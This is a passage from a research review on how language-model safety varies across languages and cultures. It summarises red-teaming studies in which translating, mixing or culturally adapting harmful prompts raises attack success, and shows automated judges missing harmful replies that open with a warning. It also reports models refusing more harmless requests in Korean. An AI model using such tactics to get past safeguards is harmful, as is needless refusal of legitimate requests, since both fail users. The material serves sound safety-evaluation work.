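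A third explanation is that the model understands the request too poorly to recognise it as harmful. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested this on three small open models in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They grouped 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with more than 1% of the archive, 78.9% in the middle group, and 43.9% in the six low-resource languages with less than 0.1%, which included Swahili, Burmese and Yoruba.

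The researchers then looked inside the models. While a model reads a prompt x, it computes a long list of numbers, h(x). They averaged these lists over harmful prompts (μ_H) and harmless prompts (μ_N) in the ten best-resourced languages, and took the direction from one average to the other:

v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

The product s(x) = h(x) · v is a harmfulness score. Removing the direction v from the computation reduced refusals of harmful prompts in the well-resourced languages to below 15% in all three models, so the models evidently rely on it to refuse. The score also separated harmful from harmless prompts in the low-resource languages. In most of the 23 languages, a random harmful prompt outscored a random harmless one more than 85% of the time. But scores in the low-resource languages were lower overall, so fewer harmful prompts scored high enough for the models to refuse them.

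Poor comprehension therefore cannot explain many of these failures. The models detect the harm, but the signal is too weak to trigger a refusal. Aziz and colleagues restored many refusals by strengthening that signal, though some prompts still got through. They used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language to set the threshold, and raised the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 34 points to 54.5. This suggests that a developer may need only a little data in a new language to partly fix the problem.

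### A missing refusal is not always harmful help

Zheng-Xin Yong and two colleagues showed in 2023 that translating requests into low-resource languages could get past GPT-4's safeguards. Yue Deng and colleagues found a similar pattern and pointed out that it affects both attackers who choose a language on purpose and ordinary users who write in an underrepresented language because it is their own.

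Dahir (2026) later showed in *SomaliBench Eval* that a refusal rate can exaggerate the danger. He gave four small open models the same 100 harmful requests in English and Somali. An automated judge sorted most replies into refusals, compliance and unclear output, and Dahir, a native Somali speaker, labelled those it declined to judge. He also asked each model 50 harmless questions in Somali and recorded how often the answers were helpful.

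| Model | English: refused / complied | Somali: refused / complied / unclear | Helpful on harmless Somali questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 / 0 | 7 / 12 / 81 | 2% |
| Aya-23-8B | 83 / 17 | 5 / 4 / 91 | 2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 / 4 | 25 / 4 / 71 | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 / 0 | 60 / 10 / 30 | 32% |

All four models refused far less in Somali, but three mostly produced replies that were incoherent, off topic or in the wrong language. Aya almost stopped refusing, yet it complied with fewer harmful requests in Somali than in English. Only nine of the 30 compliant Somali replies were coherent passages of Somali, and all nine came from Gemma, the model that refused most and knew the language best. Gemma would therefore rank as the safest of the four in Somali by number of refusals but the least safe by number of usable harmful answers. Models may become more dangerous in a language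 as they improve in it, before their safety training catches up, but four models are too few to establish this.

### Stronger models

Among more capable models, the language gap is smaller and does not always favour English. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, ran Deng's 315 prompts in ten languages on 61 configurations of models from five closed families, and collected 1.9 million replies. Some configurations were the same model with a different setting for randomness. To separate the causes of failure, they adapted a formula from educational testing, which treats a model as a student and a prompt as an exam question:

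P(safe) = σ(α_i [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability. θ_j is the general safety of model j, and δ_jL is its adjustment in language L. β_i is the difficulty of prompt i in English, γ_L is the difficulty that language L adds to every prompt, and τ_iL is the extra difficulty of prompt i in language L. α_i measures how sharply prompt i separates safer models from less safe ones.

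Failure rates ran from 2.3% for the safest Claude configuration to 28.1% for the least safe Grok one. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as the earlier research would predict. But 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English, including every Grok and DeepSeek configuration. Grok's average failure rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The researchers checked whether Grok seemed safe in other languages only because it had misunderstood the requests, and found signs of this in 2.2% of its replies. They found a similar reversal in 22 of 53 configurations on a second set of prompts, but could not explain it. For these models, an English test would overstate the failure rate in other languages, so a developer cannot assume that failure rates are lowest in English.

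Much of the pattern carried over between languages. When the researchers left one language out and predicted its results from the other nine, a randomly chosen safe result received a higher predicted chance of safety than a randomly chosen unsafe one 87.5% of the time. A model that is generally unsafe tends to stay unsafe in translation, and a prompt that generally succeeds tends to keep succeeding. Exceptions were most common in the languages with the least data. Even after allowing for each language's general effect, 44% of prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili were harder to handle safely than in English, compared with 17–27% in the other seven languages.

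Bad translation explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but it produced some of the most extreme cases. Zhang and colleagues found six severe errors, including one that turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", a harmless request that a model can answer without failing a safety test.

Open models still vary widely. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), the average attack success rate in low-resource languages ranged from 1.2% to 37.2% across seven open models. A company that builds its product on an open model therefore cannot assume that the gap between languages will be as narrow as it is in the best closed models.

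Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, covers seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests on its own, and to 99.53% with the standing instructions Anthropic uses in its consumer app. Tests that leave out a product's instructions and filters can therefore give much worse results than its users would see.

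The card gives only a combined failure rate of 5.3% for the seven languages. If each language supplied the same number of prompts, that could mean 5.3% in every language, or about 4% in six and 12% in the seventh. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, mentions only minimal differences between the same seven languages, which makes the second possibility less likely. All seven are major languages, so neither result is much evidence about Somali or Javanese.

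Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, also seems to have become less of a problem. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 2.0% of the questions in Zulu and 1.5% in Swahili, compared with 0.44% overall. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

### The joint exercise

Most of these studies relied on automated judges and checked only a sample by hand. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which a group of governments had native speakers work on every language. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links AI safety institutes and similar government offices, published the paper in January 2026. Singapore led the work, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada,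 the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They had finished the tests by February 2025, so the two open-weight models they tested, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), are now well behind the best.

The participants started from existing collections of prompts and produced over 6,000 new translations. The ten languages were English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Swahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The full set had 251 prompts on jailbreaking (attempts to make a model ignore its instructions or safeguards), 148 on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. A third model judged whether each reply was acceptable (safe and relevant) and whether it was a refusal. Native speakers then judged the same replies, and their verdict replaced the model's wherever the two differed.

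On average, 85.1% of replies from one model and 73.7% from the other were acceptable. The report does not identify which model was which. Most languages did slightly worse than English, but all stayed within about 10–15% of it. The gap appeared in Japanese and Mandarin as well as in languages with little data. Each result came from a single run, usually with few annotators, so small differences between languages mean little.

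Jailbreaking was the weakest category and intellectual property was usually the strongest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable replies to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. In the Japanese team's tests, 63.7% of these attacks succeeded against one model in Japanese, compared with 26.3% in English. The Korean team examined 127 attacks that had different outcomes in Korean and English, and 98 of them had succeeded only in Korean.

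On privacy, by contrast, the models scored lower in English than in the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. These opposite effects can cancel out in the average. In French the overall gap was only about 1 point, but the models did 6–8 points better than in English on one set of privacy prompts and 8–10 points worse on jailbreaking. A bank worried about attacks on its chatbot would therefore learn little from the French average. The averages also aren't comparable across all ten languages, because the Cantonese and Farsi teams translated only part of the set and left out the jailbreaking prompts.

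Some translations changed the test itself. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", which sounds much more innocent.

In every language, the models usually gave reasons or suggested a legal alternative when they refused. Refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to be less direct, which the participants attributed to norms of politeness. Asked about denying girls an education, a model condemned the idea firmly in English but disagreed only mildly in Farsi. Both answers counted as acceptable, so the scores don't reflect a difference that might matter to a Farsi-speaking girl. In Kiswahili, Malay and several other languages, the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions.

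Differences in tone persist in newer models. The Decoder reported an Anthropic analysis in which Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, and questioned users' assumptions more in English and Russian. That analysis did not use translated prompts, so the differences may be partly because people ask different things in different languages.

### Where the judge and the humans disagreed

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' first account of the exercise, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), reports that the automated results looked fairly similar across languages until human experts reviewed them. A developer with only the automated scores might have concluded that language hardly mattered.

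The judge and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. They disagreed on 5% or less in each of the other four languages, including English. Some of these disagreements are less serious, as in French, where the two agreed 97% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable and differed more often on whether it counted as a refusal.

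The Japanese results show how far such errors can distort a failure rate. Human annotators found 81 of one model's 400 replies unacceptable. The judge flagged 41 of these and no acceptable replies, so it reported a failure rate of 10% instead of 20%. For the other model, it caught 11 of 30 and reported 3% instead of 7.5%. The annotators could see the judge's verdicts as they worked, which may have swayed them towards agreeing with it, so the true error could be larger.

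The judge's most common error involved replies that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content, which it often accepted. In Farsi, it also missed refusals unless they came at the very beginning, although polite Farsi refusals often start with an explanation. In one example, the judge objected to a Farsi story about a man with an Afghan name who defended his town with illegal ammunition, but accepted the English version, in which the man had a Western name.

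Newer judges appear to be better. GPT-5.2, which Zhang and colleagues used, agreed with two human evaluators on 93–97% of a sample of 300 replies. However, native speakers helped with only three of the ten languages. For others, the evaluators relied on Google Translate, which may hide details that a native speaker would notice.

### What the Frontier Model Forum recommends

The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief concerns cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but most of its advice on language would apply to other harms. It recommends that developers have native speakers write the attacks instead of relying only on machine-translated English prompts, and that they check an automated judge separately in each language before trusting it. It also recommends reporting results by language, dialect or script, type of harm and method of attack, along with how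 often the raters disagreed, instead of publishing one overall score. The joint exercise supports the last two recommendations, since its judge was much less accurate in some languages than in others and its averages hid large gaps.

The brief also advises developers to test the model and the finished product separately. If the product gives a harmful answer in Thai, the fault may lie in the model's training or in a filter added later, and the two need different fixes.

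No company can test all of the world's 7,000 or so languages in depth, and most safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20. The forum proposes three tiers: full testing for priority languages, basic testing for a further group, and a minimum safety standard for languages with little data. Tests against deliberate attacks should cover more languages than ordinary use would justify, because anyone with translation software can make a dangerous request in a language they don't speak.

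These recommendations come from developers, and the brief reports no test of whether they work. Some will also be hard to follow. The forum wants testers with both native fluency and expertise in fields such as virology, and acknowledges that such people are scarce. Sending dangerous prompts to translators and annotation companies also makes the prompts more likely to leak.

### Dialects and mixed languages

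A developer may test in the users' own language and still miss how they write it. The Farsi team in the joint exercise translated its prompts into formal Farsi, but people may well chat in informal Farsi, which differs substantially. The test also left out Dari and Tajik, closely related varieties that millions of people speak in Afghanistan and Tajikistan.

Cantonese is mainly a spoken language and has no standard written form. The team chose the Hong Kong variety in traditional characters, and neither model listed Cantonese as a supported language. One model answered half of the prompts entirely in English and 42% entirely in Mandarin. The other answered 43% in Mandarin and 42% in a mixture of Cantonese and Mandarin. Both models seem to have understood much of the input, but the "Cantonese" results largely describe answers in other languages. One model also gave over 75% of its Telugu answers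 in English, and Malay answers drifted towards Indonesian. A bilingual annotator may therefore accept an English warning that a user who reads only Telugu can't understand.

Many bilingual people also mix languages within a sentence, or write one language in another's script. Vij and colleagues note that Telugu speakers online often use Roman letters and mix in English or Hindi words. Dan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Haneul Yoo and others, who found that harmful requests in mixed languages drew unsafe answers more effectively than requests in a single language. Yoo's team mixed languages deliberately, but people who write this way every day could run into the same weakness by accident, and a test that uses only single-language prompts would miss it.

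Toxicity filters sometimes make the opposite error and flag dialect words, or slurs that a group has reclaimed, as abuse. Dan and colleagues warn that efforts to make models less toxic may therefore suppress legitimate speech. Compared with speakers of the standard language, dialect speakers could receive more harmful answers, more needless refusals, or both.

There is much less evidence on dialect than on translation. The joint exercise recorded dialect problems in passing. It did not, for example, run the same prompts in formal and informal Farsi, so it gives no estimate of how much the failure rate changes between varieties of the same language.

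## What changes when the test is adapted to local life

A translated prompt keeps the setting of the original. For example, a request for help deceiving the American tax authority is still about American taxes after it is translated into Korean, and few people in Seoul would send it. To learn how a system handles Korean taxes, quarrels and prejudices, a developer has to write them into the test. Cultural adaptation, which some papers call transcreation, means rewriting a test prompt around local people, places, laws and conflicts while keeping its harmful aim.

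Two studies from 2026 adapted prompts for Korea, among other things, and reached opposite results. In one, every model gave harmful answers more often to adapted prompts than to translated ones. In the other, moving a prompt from an American to a Korean setting made the answers less harmful on average.

### How testers adapt a prompt

In *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts*, Choi, Lim and Kim (2026) started with English prompts from at least six existing collections and kept only those that six leading models all assigned to the same category of harm. A language model then replaced the content of each prompt with labelled blanks. For example, a request for an article disparaging Black people in New York as lazy became a request to disparage some group in some place for some supposed trait. The model filled the blanks with material that local experts had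 collected from news articles, laws and online communities, and the experts reviewed the results. The example became a request to disparage people from Gyeongsang as violent in the Korean version, people from Kansai as loud and rude in the Japanese, people from Isan as lazy in the Thai, and ethnic Vietnamese as dishonest in the Khmer.

These four requests have the same structure, but they are not equally serious. Jokes about loud people from Kansai are common in Japan, while hostility to ethnic Vietnamese in Cambodia has a history of deadly violence. Adapting a request to a new place can therefore change how serious the harm is. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) acknowledge this problem in *How I Aligned Your Model*, where their adapted prompts keep the harm labels of the English originals. One model wrote a "cultural card" for each language, listing local groups, organisations, events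 and institutions, and a second model checked it. Automating the whole adaptation process let them cover up to 60 languages, far more than a team of experts could.

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, relied on people instead. Native Korean speakers identified each American reference, replaced it with a Korean counterpart of similar role and scale, and translated the prompt. They then translated it back into English to check that the meaning had survived. For example, Groom Lake, an American military test site, became the Anheung Test Site. Adapting a task took 30–60 minutes, compared with 10–25 for translation alone. At that rate, adapting the 670 tasks that needed it would have taken 335–670 hours for Korea alone.

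Lee's contributors mostly replaced one reference with another, while Choi's method could also add details that the English prompt lacked.

### Higher attack success in four languages

For each of Korean, Japanese, Thai and Khmer, Choi and colleagues paired 500 translated prompts with 500 adapted from the same English originals. They sent the prompts to four small open models (7 to 12 billion parameters), and GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer broke the policy for its category. The attack success rate was higher for the adapted prompts in all 16 combinations of model and language, by an average of 9.3 percentage points.

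| Language | Translated | Adapted | Change | Smallest and largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 29.1% | 38.2% | +9.1 | +2.8 (Llama), +14.8 (Gemma) |
| Japanese | 25.9% | 33.8% | +7.9 | +5.2 (Qwen), +11.0 (EXAONE) |
| Thai | 36.0% | 47.8% | +11.8 | +9.1 (Qwen), +18.2 (Gemma) |
| Khmer | 51.6% | 60.1% | +8.5 | +2.6 (EXAONE), +18.6 (Gemma) |

Google's Gemma had the lowest attack success on translated prompts in every language, but the largest average increase on adapted prompts, about 15 points. In Korean and Thai, a developer looking for the safest model would therefore have picked Gemma based on the translated prompts but Qwen based on the adapted ones. The differences between the two models are fairly small, particularly in Korean, so another set of prompts might reverse the ranking again.

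The adapted prompts succeeded more often in 44 of the 48 combinations of language and harm category, but the increase varied widely. The table shows six of the 12 categories, averaged over the four models.

| Category | Korean | Japanese | Thai | Khmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and hate | +20.8 | +5.6 | +9.8 | +24.4 |
| Security threats | +19.5 | +6.4 | +13.2 | +23.8 |
| Privacy violations | +10.7 | +10.3 | +14.5 | +10.4 |
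| False or misleading information | −15.5 | +7.4 | +20.3 | +5.4 |
| Illegal activities | +21.3 | −1.5 | +6.1 | −9.2 |
| Sensitive information about organisations | −3.0 | +4.2 | +3.3 | +4.8 |

Privacy results varied least between countries. Choi and colleagues suggest this is because people in all four countries use similar social media and messaging services, so a privacy violation looks much the same in each. They attribute the differences in other categories to local conflicts, such as ethnic and political tension in Cambodia. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results.

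All four exceptions appear in the table. If the 500 prompts were spread evenly over the 12 categories, each figure is based on about 42 prompts and 167 answers per condition. The declines of 1.5 and 3.0 points would then represent three and five answers, which could easily be chance. The 15.5-point decline for false information in Korean would represent 26 answers, which is harder to dismiss as chance. A developer who adapted only that category for Korea would have concluded that adaptation makes a test easier for the model to pass.

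### Local, or only more specific?

An adapted prompt may succeed because it mentions something local, or because it is more specific. A vague request tends to get a vague answer, which a judge will often accept. Naming a group, a place and a grievance in the same request makes the model more likely to give an answer that clearly breaks the rules, even if those details come from the wrong country.

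Choi and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 score the prompts themselves. One of the scores, from 0 to 5, measured how many of the details expected for its category a prompt contained, with required details counting for 80% and optional ones for 20%. Adapted prompts scored higher on average in all four languages. In Japanese, the translated prompts scored only 0.56 for toxic language and 1.43 for sexual content, low enough that many of them can hardly have tested their category. After adaptation, the scores were 4.25 and 4.83. These two categories also had the largest increases in attack success in Japanese, at 14.1 and 20.0 points. In these two cases at least, much of the apparent effect of local content may come from fixing weak prompts.

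The Thai results show that missing details can't be the whole explanation. Thai had the largest increase in attack success of the four languages, although its average score for detail hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.31. In five Thai categories, the adapted prompts scored lower for detail than the translated ones, yet attack success rose in all five. The Thai prompts also became more plausible as things a person might really ask, which is a third possible cause. The prompts with the greatest cultural depth didn't always succeed most often. The Khmer prompts on illegal activities scored 2.93 out of 3 for cultural depth, but their success rate fell.

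Larger and newer models are also affected. For *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) faithfully translated 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a public English collection, into seven African languages. They also adapted each prompt to African life, in the same seven languages and in English. Adaptation raised attack success for all nine models compared. Averaged over English and the African languages, the rate rose from 2.6% to 10.9% for GPT-5.2, from 13.5% to 27.5% for GPT-4o, and from 4.1% to 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.8.

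The researchers state that the adapted prompts are typically richer than the originals, which contained few names, and are not directly equivalent to them. In English alone, adaptation raised attack success from 1% to 7% for GPT-5.2, from 3% to 23% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 11% for Claude Opus 4.8. For eight of the nine models, the increase in English was larger than the average increase in the African languages. Because the language stayed the same, the increase in English must come from the African setting, the added detail or the novelty of the prompts. Novelty could matter because JailbreakBench has been public since 2024, and developers may have trained their models to refuse its prompts or close variants of them. Testers who know Nigeria or Kenya well could have found many of these failures in English.

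Neuwinger and colleagues ran the best available test of whether local names matter in themselves. They filled the same blanks with either generic or local content, so the two versions were much closer in detail than in the other two studies. They compared the results for seven leading open models across 58 languages on one collection of prompts and 43 languages on another. Local content clearly lowered attack success for five of the seven models on the first collection and six on the second. The largest drop was from 13.1% to 5.9%, for the Swiss model Apertus-70B. For the smaller Apertus-8B, attack success rose from 10.1% to 12.4% on the first collection but fell from 10.5% to 8.7% on the second.

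The model that filled in the local content could also rephrase the sentence around it. To separate the two changes, Neuwinger and colleagues produced another set of local prompts in which only the grammar of the surrounding sentence could change, and tested it on two models in 12 languages. Local content by itself made little difference to how often these models gave harmful answers. Apertus-8B gave harmful answers to 11.2% of the generic prompts, 13.1% of the local prompts with fixed wording and 13.9% of the local prompts with free wording. For Olmo-3.1-32B, the figures were 14.0%, 13.3% and 14.4%.

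Adapting the prompts to local life did change which requests succeeded. Neuwinger and colleagues measured the overlap between the translated and local prompts as the number of behaviours that both sets elicited divided by the number that at least one set elicited. It was 0.45 for one model and 0.40 for the other. If each set had elicited 100 behaviours, an overlap of 0.43 would mean that 60 were common to both and 40 were unique to each. They conclude that local prompts expose failures that translation misses.

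This is probably right, but the overlap needs a baseline, because swapping one generic detail for another also changes which requests succeed. Elsewhere in the same study, the researchers filled each translated template up to five times with different generic content. Olmo-3.1-32B gave a harmful answer to the first version for 10.6% of the templates, and to at least one version for 21.5%. Some of the failures that appeared only with local content might therefore also have appeared if the researchers had tried different generic content.

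### Language and setting in *ROK-FORTRESS*

Choi and colleagues compared two versions of each prompt in the same language. Lee and colleagues varied the language too. They wrote each of their 670 culture-specific tasks in four versions, one for each combination of language (English or Korean) and setting (American or Korean). This design separates the effect of language from the effect of setting. Another 565 tasks mentioned nothing specific to any country, so they needed only an English and a Korean version. The 1,235 tasks covered weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence, crime, and leaks of military or infrastructure secrets. Most used a trick to get past a model's safeguards, such as role-play or disguised text.

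Instead of recording only whether an attack succeeded, Lee and colleagues scored how much harmful information the answer contained. Experts wrote up to seven yes-or-no questions for each task, and each question had a weight from 1 (general information) to 3 (information that could directly enable a serious attack). If y_i is 1 when the answer to question i is yes and 0 otherwise, and w_i is the weight of the question, the risk of one response is

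r = Σ w_i y_i / Σ w_i

A safe refusal scores zero. The model's overall score is the average of r over all tasks, multiplied by 100.

Suppose a task has three questions weighted 1, 2 and 3. An English answer that provides all three kinds of information scores 100, and a Korean answer that provides only the least serious kind scores 17. An ordinary attack success rate might count both as successes and so show no difference between the languages.

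The researchers tested 14 models: five closed (including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5), five open, and four from Korean companies. On tasks with no particular setting, switching from English to Korean lowered the risk score by about 10 points on average. Twelve of the 14 models scored lower in Korean, and the drop for Mistral Large 3 was 28 points. On culture-specific tasks, moving from an American to a Korean setting lowered the score by about 4 points, averaged over both languages. With English prompts, the Korean setting lowered the score for all 14 models.

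For most models, the effects of language and setting roughly added up. For two Korean models, K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, switching to Korean had an effect about 7 points smaller when the setting was already Korean. One possible explanation is that the language and the setting both signal a Korean context to these models, so the second signal adds less. The other two Korean models did not show this pattern, and a translation-only test would have missed it.

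These averages also hide many changes in the opposite direction. Lee and colleagues examined 1,824 cases in which the same model gave a safe answer in one setting and an unsafe one in the other. The Korean version was safer in 1,072 of these and less safe in 751, or 41%. For example, Llama 4 Maverick refused a request about smuggling from Mexico into the United States, but produced a plan when the route ran from China to Korea. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a detailed answer to a request for an untraceable gun in Dallas, but refused when the city was Incheon, citing local law. A Korean developer who saw only the lower average score would have no reason to look for the smuggling failure. Neuwinger and colleagues likewise found, in far more languages, that a local setting can produce failures the original test missed even when it hardly changes the failure rate or lowers it.

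### Plain requests

The drop in Korean was surprising because earlier translation research, including work by Yong and Deng, had mostly found the opposite. Lee and colleagues suspected that the tricks in their prompts caused the drop. They reduced every prompt to a short, plain request for the same harmful thing, translated and adapted these requests as before, and recorded how often each model complied.

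| Average drop from English to Korean | Original prompts (risk score) | Plain requests (compliance rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models | 4.0 points | 4.5 points |
| Open models | 13.7 points | −6.0 points |

Models complied with only 9.6% of the plain requests overall. The closed models were still safer in Korean than in English, by about the same margin as with the original prompts. The open models' compliance had dropped far more in Korean than the closed models' with the original prompts, but with plain requests they complied more often in Korean than in English, as earlier research would lead us to expect. Among the Korean models, HyperCLOVA X complied 15 points less often in Korean, while K-EXAONE and Solar Open hardly changed.

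The two columns measure slightly different things. The classifier for plain requests checked only whether the model addressed the question, so a cautious, general answer counted as compliance. Some of the extra compliance in Korean may therefore have been harmless. Still, the reversal for open models is too large to ignore, and it would be hard to explain if Korean simply made these models more careful.

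### Refusals of harmless requests

A model can lower its risk score by refusing more prompts of every kind. *ROK-FORTRESS* paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same topic, which a model ought to answer. The table shows how often models refused the harmless prompts.

| Version of the harmless request | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| English, American or no particular setting | 7.0% | 4.6% |
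| Korean, American or no particular setting | 11.3% | 5.9% |
| English, Korean setting | 10.9% | 6.7% |
| Korean, Korean setting | 14.7% | 7.9% |

The closed models refused about one harmless request in 14 in English, and one in seven when both the language and the setting were Korean. Korean users would find the models worse to use, even though they look safer on the harmful prompts. The comparison isn't exact, because the first two rows include the 565 tasks without a particular setting and the last two don't. The harmless requests were also deliberately borderline, so refusals of everyday questions should be much rarer.

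Extra refusals explain only part of the lower risk scores in Korean, because the models also gave away less when they did answer. When Lee and colleagues excluded refusals and looked only at substantive answers to the harmful prompts, the average score was still 9.9 points lower in Korean than in English, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 14 models.

### Judges chosen in English

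The lower Korean scores could also have come from measurement error, since the joint exercise had already shown that an automated judge can miss harmful answers in some languages. Lee and colleagues checked for this more thoroughly than most. Two people labelled the answers to 1,489 questions, which were versions of 97 tasks, and agreed on 94% of them. The researchers then tried 24 configurations of language models as judges and ranked all 2,024 possible three-judge panels, each deciding by majority vote.

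They ranked the panels by F1, which combines two kinds of accuracy. Precision (P) is the share of items the panel flagged that really were harmful, and recall (R) is the share of harmful items that it flagged:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The panel that did best on the original English prompts scored 0.882 on them but 0.754 on the adapted Korean prompts, where the best panel scored 0.855. A team that chose its judges on the English prompts and reused them in Korea would have lost a good deal of accuracy without knowing it.

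Some of this decline was to be expected, because the best of 2,024 panels on a small set of tasks usually owes part of its score to luck, which doesn't carry over to another set. But almost every individual judge also agreed less with the human labels in Korean than in English, so selection doesn't explain all of the decline. Lee and colleagues chose a panel of one Korean, one American and one Chinese model. It was not the best for any version, but it scored at least 0.783 on all four.

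The choice of panel made little difference to the risk scores. On the labelled tasks, the human verdicts gave an average risk of 34.7 out of 100, and five different panels gave averages between 34.8 and 37.1. A panel's overestimates and underestimates of risk largely cancel out in an average, but they still matter to a developer who wants to know which particular answers were harmful. The human labels also showed a drop in Korean for all five models in the labelled sample, though it was statistically significant for only two. Bad judging is therefore unlikely to explain the main result.

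Akinode and colleagues found larger differences between languages. GPT-4.1 agreed with the majority of three native speakers on about 80% of answers in Swahili but 57% in Amharic, which has its own script. Like Dahir, they put answers that neither refused nor helped in a separate category. Adapted prompts produced more of these answers than translated prompts did, so some of the failures that adaptation reveals are confused answers.

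### Why the two studies disagree

Choi and colleagues and Lee and colleagues disagree about the effect of a local setting. Choi's team found that local content raised attack success in Korean by 9.1 points. Lee's team found that, with the prompts already in Korean, a Korean setting lowered the risk score for 11 of 14 models. The 10-point drop that Lee's team found from English to Korean doesn't conflict with Choi's study, which compared translated with adapted prompts in the same language and had no English results.

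Choi's models were small and fairly old, while most of Lee's were among the strongest available when the work began. Lee and colleagues suggest that local content may expose weaknesses in models with little safety training, while leading models respond to it with uneven caution. This may partly explain the different results, but *TukaBench* found increases in leading closed models too. Llama-3.1-8B also appears in both Choi's study and Neuwinger's. Local content raised its attack success by an average of 6.7 points in Choi's four languages and lowered it by an average of 2.7 points in Neuwinger's 58. The languages and judges differed between the two studies, but the model was the same, so weak safety training can't explain this contrast.

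The way each team built its prompts fits the results better. Choi's and Akinode's studies found clear increases, and their adaptations usually added detail. Lee's and Neuwinger's found small changes or decreases, and their adaptations mostly replaced one detail with another. This suggests that much of the increase comes from richer, more realistic requests and that a local name alone does little, but four studies are too few to be sure. A direct test, which none of the four included, would add equally rich American details to the English originals, translate them, and compare them with the local versions.

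The kinds of harm also differed. Choi's 12 categories included insults, discrimination and sexual content, while Lee's tasks were mostly requests for dangerous information. A model needs little local knowledge to write an insulting article about a neighbouring region, but much more to describe the weak points of a Korean facility. A model that knows less about Korea may give a vaguer answer, which scores lower. Lee's method would correctly record this as less harm, but the reason would be the model's ignorance rather than its safety training, and a later model may know more.

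Scoring explains less of the difference than one might expect. When Lee and colleagues repeated their analysis with a yes-or-no measure, which counted an answer as harmful if it met any of the criteria, Korean still scored lower.

### Attacks that travel badly

Lee and colleagues offer another explanation for their result, which applies to any test written in one country and adapted for another. Expert red-teamers had refined the attacks by trying them repeatedly on American models such as GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. An attack refined this way may depend on a particular phrase, its rhythm, or a reference that an American reader would recognise, so a translator can preserve the prompt's aim and still lose what made it work.

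Attack success can fall after translation simply because testers kept only the tricks that worked in the original language. Suppose any given trick has a 30% chance of working on a model in English and, independently, a 30% chance in Korean. Testers try 1,000 tricks in English and keep the 300 that work. When they translate these into Korean, about 90 work. Attack success has fallen from 100% to 30%, although the model is no safer in Korean. Testers who started in Korean and translated into English would find the same drop. Real tricks that work in one language are more likely than average to work in another, so the true drop should be smaller, but there will usually still be one.

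The results for plain requests support this explanation, at least for open models. Without the tricks, translation had little left to damage, and these models no longer appeared safe in Korean. The drop remained for closed models, which Lee and colleagues attribute to safety training that treats Korean as a warning sign.

*TukaBench* provides some independent evidence. Besides the JailbreakBench prompts, it contains 343 new ones that data collectors in Nigeria wrote in English. The researchers discarded those that GPT-5.2 refused too easily, and translators translated the rest into the African languages. On the JailbreakBench prompts, eight of the nine models were safer in English than in the African languages on average. On the new prompts, six of the nine were less safe in English. Claude Opus 4.8's failure rate, for example, rose from 2% in English and about 4% in the African languages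 to 20% and 12%.

The age of a prompt may therefore bias a comparison between languages. Developers have had years to train their models on well-known English prompts, so the models look safer in English than in translation. An attack that testers have only just refined in English has the opposite effect. Neither comparison shows how the model would respond to an attacker who works in the other language from the start.

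A developer who takes a test abroad can therefore learn more from attacks that succeed than from attacks that fail. If adapted attacks succeed, the weakness is real, whatever made them work, but if they fail, the system may be safe or the attacks may have become less effective when they were adapted. Lee and colleagues give the same warning about their ranking of the Korean models, because nobody had refined the attacks against those models. To find out which explanation is right, testers in the new country would have to work as the first team did at home, trying an attack, seeing how it fails, changing it and trying again.

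## Whether the identity of the red-teamer matters

A developer who wants attacks that start in the new country still has to decide whom to recruit there. Many researchers say that a red team should include members of the communities the system might harm. According to *Organization Matters*, their lived experience often reveals harms that others overlook. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that testers drawn from a whole country or region bring its norms and values into the test. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither comes with a comparison of what insiders and outsiders find.

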